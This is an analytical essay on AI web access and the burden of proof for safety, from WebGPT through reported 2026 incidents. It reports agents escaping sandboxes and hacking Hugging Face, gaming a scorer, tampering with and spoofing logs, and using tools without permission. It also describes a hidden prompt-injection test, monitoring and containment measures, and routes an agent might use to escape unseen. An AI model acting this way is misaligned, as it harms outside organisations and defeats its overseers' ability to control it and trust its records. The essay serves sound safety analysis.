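Laboratory figures are also a poor guide to how often a user will encounter an attack. That depends partly on who the user is, because an attacker who wants to read a particular person's email can send that person a message containing the attack.

*Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, a small test by the trade publication Search Engine World, suggests that crude attacks now mostly fail. The test used a web page about an invented brand of earbuds, with a hidden instruction to call the earbuds the best on the market. One of the twelve assistants obeyed, and three warned the user.

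So Riedl's 2023 trick would now fail with most assistants, but a determined attacker still has a fair chance of succeeding. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, counted ten products in which Rehberger had reported such weaknesses in the first half of August 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. That November, Willison (2025) noted that Google listed data theft through the browser agent in its programming tool Antigravity as a known issue it was working to fix. In December, Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, observed that no headline-grabbing attack had yet caused real economic harm, and worried that companies were getting used to the risk as a result.

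### Could OpenAI have foreseen it in 2021?

The WebGPT team could have asked what would happen if a web page contained an instruction. Their software put strangers' words into the same text as the task, and they had already made sure that a page could not imitate a link. Web programmers had known for years about SQL injection, a comparable attack on databases. Models that follow written instructions also existed by then, since one set of questions in the paper's appendix has WebGPT check answers written by an "instruction-following model".

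But a web page could have done little harm to WebGPT at the time. The model had learned only to browse and answer questions, so a sentence on a page was less likely to divert it than a chatbot trained to follow instructions. It also lost sight of a page's text when it moved on, apart from any passages it had quoted, and only the titles of links it had clicked stayed in the record. At worst, a hostile page could have wasted some of the model's 100 actions or slipped an advertisement into an answer. Few people were writing pages for language models to read, and there was no private data to steal.

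The omission therefore doesn't undermine OpenAI's rating of WebGPT's risk as "very low". The danger became serious about fifteen months later, when companies gave models that readily follow instructions access to people's conversations, files and mail. It was broadly foreseeable, and a sentence about it in 2021 would have been more useful to the people who built those products than the warning about Wikipedia.

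## Did the proof of safety demanded for web access rise with capability?

In the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues thought that much more capable models might pose much more serious risks than WebGPT did. They argued that as models' capabilities increase, "so should the burden of proof of safety for giving them access to the ...". They wanted this to apply "even at train time", and suggested tripwire tests as part of the proof.

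Under this proposal, a developer must justify a connection before making it, and cannot rely only on the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far. Training a model on the live web needs separate justification, even if the developer never releases the model. But the proposal does not specify the level of capability at which the burden of proof rises, how much risk is acceptable, or who decides whether a developer has met the burden.

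Developers demanded more evidence of safety as models improved, but until mid-2026 they mostly demanded it before release. Specific rules for internet access during training came only after agents had escaped from test environments. By November 2026, OpenAI had decided to train its most capable models without live internet access.

### What would count as proof?

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies write a document called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. The context matters for web access, because an argument that a model is safe with a search engine doesn't show that it is safe with web forms.

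The WebGPT paper's safety case is very short and rests on a narrow interface and a weak model. Once a model is no longer weak, the developer has to replace the claim of weakness with another argument. The developer could try to show that the model won't misuse its access, that barriers will hold if it tries, or that someone will notice and stop it in time.

A developer can estimate the risk of harm by combining how often a model tries to misuse its access, how often a barrier fails, and how often monitoring misses an escape. If these rates are 1%, 1% and 10%, harm follows in one run out of 100,000. But multiplying them is valid only if each rate still holds once the earlier failures have happened. A barrier that fails once in 100 accidents may fail far more often against a model looking for a weakness, and a model trying to escape may also hide from the monitor. The developer therefore has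 to test the barriers and monitors against a capable model that is trying to defeat them.

### What can a tripwire show?

A tripwire test for a successor to WebGPT could use a working copy of an encyclopaedia that anyone can edit. Researchers would ask a question, remove the source that answers it, and see whether the model writes one itself. If it does, they will know that the model forges evidence under some conditions, and they should not connect it to the real encyclopaedia.

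It is harder to learn much from a model that leaves the article alone. Suppose it has a probability p of taking each opportunity, and researchers see it pass up *n* opportunities in a row. The highest value of p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to 12,000 browsing attempts, roughly the number the largest WebGPT model made during reinforcement learning. It overstates the danger for most tasks because it counts every attempt as offering an opportunity like the planted one.

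| Planted opportunities, all passed up | Highest plausible rate of forgery | Forgeries in 12,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 350 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 36 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 4 |
| 36,000 | 0.008% | about 1 |

To bring the last column down to one, researchers need three times as many clean tests as there are attempts in the run. If a stronger model could do ten times as much damage with each exploit, they would need ten times as many clean tests to keep the expected damage the same, which is one sense in which the burden of proof should rise with capability.

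Even these numbers hold only if the model stays the same and mistakes the tests for real tasks. Training changes the model, and reward can make a rare exploit common, so researchers would have to repeat the tests throughout the run. A capable model may also recognise a planted opportunity. If it spots nine out of ten and behaves well in those, only a tenth of the tests count, and the plausible rate of forgery is ten times as high. Models are likely to get better at spotting tests, so researchers will learn less from each test at the stage when they need more evidence.

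A tripwire also depends on somebody reacting to it. OpenAI had warnings without planting any tripwires, because its agents had exploited security flaws and broken out of test environments before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that OpenAI missed several of these signs and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack.

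### From GPT-4's tests to capability thresholds

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 reported an early attempt to test the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, examined whether the model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Its researchers let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In these preliminary tests, they found it ineffective at replicating on its own. They could not fine-tune it for the tasks, and they did not test the final version.

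This was better evidence than the WebGPT team had offered, because outsiders had given the model a chance to try. But they tested it when most of the training was over, so the result could inform the decision to release GPT-4 but not decisions about its access during training. What a model can do also depends on its tools, and nine days after launching GPT-4, OpenAI announced plugins, which gave ChatGPT many new ones.

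Governments and companies then began to set thresholds in advance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers specify levels of risk, commit to safeguards for each, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards were missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development and deployment in the policies it compared. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, grew out of the team that had tested GPT-4.

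In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the first framework's separate thresholds for release and for further training. The second version has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release.

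The rule for Critical models is the nearest equivalent in these policies to "even at train time" in the 2021 proposal. Nakano and colleagues wanted developers to justify connecting a model to the web, with more evidence for stronger models. Under the framework, however, the duty begins when a model crosses a capability threshold, and connecting a model below that threshold to the internet during training does not trigger it.

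According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model in the July attack was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI judged for the first time that a model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that model was Astra, a later one. So agents below the Critical threshold, as OpenAI then applied it, had already done the kind of damage that safeguards during development are meant to prevent.

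Other documents have a different focus. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally where they might circumvent oversight. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. This commitment puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the WebGPT team wanted, but the argument concerns the model's goals rather than its connection to the web.

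### Granted access and failed isolation

OpenAI chose to connect WebGPT to the web in 2021, whereas the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that were supposed to have no web access.

In July, OpenAI was internally testing its models' cybersecurity skills with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

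OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised message board. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

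According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account of the report by the technology company noze, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. In both this case and the Wikipedia example from 2021, a model changes something outside its task because the change might raise its score, and the people affected have nothing to do with the task. However, the agents went much further than an edit, and they had to break out first.

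The attack happened during evaluation, so it does not show that training had rewarded this behaviour. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR says a full investigation should find out, among other things, whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the causes. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

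The outside review was much narrower. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That left out May and June, when the behaviour first appeared and OpenAI missed warnings of it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum post about the report, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American plane crash investigators have. The reviewers, however, stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

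Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Models in these evaluations have to attack a target, and the setup error let Claude reach real ones. The breaches are weaker evidence of a model's determination to escape than the OpenAI attack is, but that made no difference to the organisations affected.

The UK government's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned live actions in 10 of 122 runs. Because the total is known, readers can calculate that about 8% of runs had such actions, which they couldn't do from a report of a single breach. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%, and it would apply only to similar models and tasks.

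OpenAI's next escape happened during training on 20 September, when an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to the worry in the WebGPT paper about access "at train time", though OpenAI had not meant to give the agent that access.

| Case | Stage | Had the developer granted internet access? | What the models did |
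|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 2021 | Training and use | Yes, for searches and existing links | Browsed, with no reported damage |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Evaluation | No | Escaped and broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | Evaluation | Not intentionally | Breached three organisations |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training | No, but the restrictions had a gap | Queried a public chatbot |

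None of the three cases from 2026 involved a customer using a released product, so requiring proof of safety only before release would have been too late for all of them.

### Pauses and new rules

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones, and said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

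Before July, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run and every use of a model with tools. OpenAI then required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model used tools. These rules are closer to the 2021 proposal than the thresholds were, because they depend on both what a model can do and what it can reach. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

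Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a problem. Staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. This allows up to an hour before a pause, which is a long time given that the agents in July found their cheat in less than four hours.

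OpenAI paused for a second time after the September escape, and during that pause, on 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

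The guidelines divide the technical work into alignment, containment and monitoring. Many of the guidelines address problems that had just occurred. For example, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a recommendation to store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. In the July case, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI also wants developers to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to block a run if the figure is too high. That would help with the weakness of tripwires described above, provided the measurement is reliable.

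A safety case also needs someone to challenge it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), by 卜淑情 in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument, writes a dissent and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader each review the case, and any of them can stop the run. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically.

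The guidelines fill in much of what Nakano and colleagues had left open. They specify when the proof is required, who judges it and some of the evidence the judges should see. But all three judges work for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply when employees or customers use the finished model.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it did everything on its list. He did not think this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he had long worried about relying on lists, which cover only the dangers their writers thought of. He also wanted OpenAI to treat an attempted escape as an incident even if a barrier stopped it or the model gave up. Otherwise, a developer with good barriers could record no incidents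 while its models kept trying to escape.

People also disagreed about how much risk to others was acceptable. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who objected that OpenAI seemed to take its training as a given and promise only to minimise incidents. Heelan thought the company should train only if it could guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so was the company's problem. Mowshowitz was willing to accept some expected damage, as long as it had a clear limit and OpenAI could and did pay for it.

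Heelan's standard is hard to meet by testing because, as the formula for tripwires shows, no number of clean runs can bring the highest plausible rate of harm to zero. In practice, a developer who accepted his standard would have to avoid live access and make the isolation very strong. Mowshowitz's standard could allow a connection, but only after someone had estimated the worst likely damage, which nobody can do well for the most capable models.

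### Training resumes without the web

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened security and barred internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation, and a large exercise in which the company's strongest models tried to escape from them.

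OpenAI told the agents in this exercise to look for a way out, so the exercise, unlike a tripwire, tested what they could do rather than what they would choose to do. They found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet, and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it restarted training.

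The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that sets off an alarm. OpenAI was therefore relying on its monitors to catch what the barriers missed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

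OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, turned the restriction into a general policy. OpenAI wrote that, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, the responsible approach was to train frontier models with "no live internet access". A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. It gets more access at each stage, as OpenAI gains confidence in its behaviour.

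In 2021, the phrase "even at train time" suggested that people might assume training was the safer period. OpenAI now treats training as the period when a model should have the least access, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. A company can restrict access during training more easily than it could have in 2021, since models can learn a good deal about searching from stored or simulated pages.

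OpenAI also prepared for the restriction to fail. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The company can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though this doesn't include the time taken to decide to give the order.

In the same period, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release, after finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes used outside tools and services without permission, even when that might be unsafe. Astra was not among the models whose training OpenAI had paused, but the decision not to release it suggests that evidence about how a model uses its access could now stop a launch.

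By December OpenAI was proposing the same principle for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, they wanted the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. They left open who would enforce the limits.

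They also suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second limitation matters for web access because reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model much better at using a browser, or at escaping from a sandbox, while its ability to predict the next word stays about the same. A burden of proof tied mainly to perplexity might therefore not rise when it should. OpenAI proposed combining perplexity with other evaluations, and decisions about web access would have to rely mostly on those.

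### How the events bear on the early arguments

The WebGPT paper's warning about more capable models has held up best. The paper said that a capable enough system could turn limited access into wider access, and agents have now done so more than once. The July models were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so their attack is poor evidence about products such as an assistant that looks up train times. It is better evidence about the risks in how developers train and test models, because they do run such tests, and the September escape happened during a training task.

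Hilton had hoped that early work on web access would build good habits while the stakes were low. His supporters can point out that OpenAI published a long account of its failure, let outsiders examine part of it, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. The attack also led a company to slow down and spend heavily on prevention, as Christiano had expected a visible case of reward hacking to do. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), called the attack "a major warning shot" but added that it might be the last.

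Critics can answer that OpenAI adopted good practices only after the damage. It had written in 2021 that access during training needed proof of safety, yet in 2026 it was still not monitoring all training runs that involved tool use. It missed warnings for weeks, and a second model got out two months after the first group. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On this reading, the early work produced the right principle, but OpenAI did not put it into practice. The record of 2026 fits the critics' account better, since OpenAI attributed its new rules to that summer's incidents and not to anything it had learned from WebGPT.

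Habryka expected companies to need containment for AI systems they did not trust, while Christiano denied that this was the main plan. OpenAI now says it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". That supports Habryka's forecast about what companies would need, but it doesn't show that connecting WebGPT made containment harder, because the agents of 2026 mostly escaped containment through technical weaknesses, not because anyone had grown used to giving them access.

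Christiano also thought that intelligence adds far more risk than web access does. The July attack partly supports him, because OpenAI had withheld access and the agents were capable enough to obtain it. If any sufficiently clever model can escape isolation, withholding the web removes little of the danger from the models that matter most. But the agents could not have harmed Hugging Face without reaching it, and in Anthropic's misconfigured tests the victim was real instead of simulated because there was an internet connection. The September escape is also easier to explain if access matters. It involved one of OpenAI's most capable models, but the gap gave the model only limited internet access, and OpenAI contained the incident after the model had queried a chatbot.
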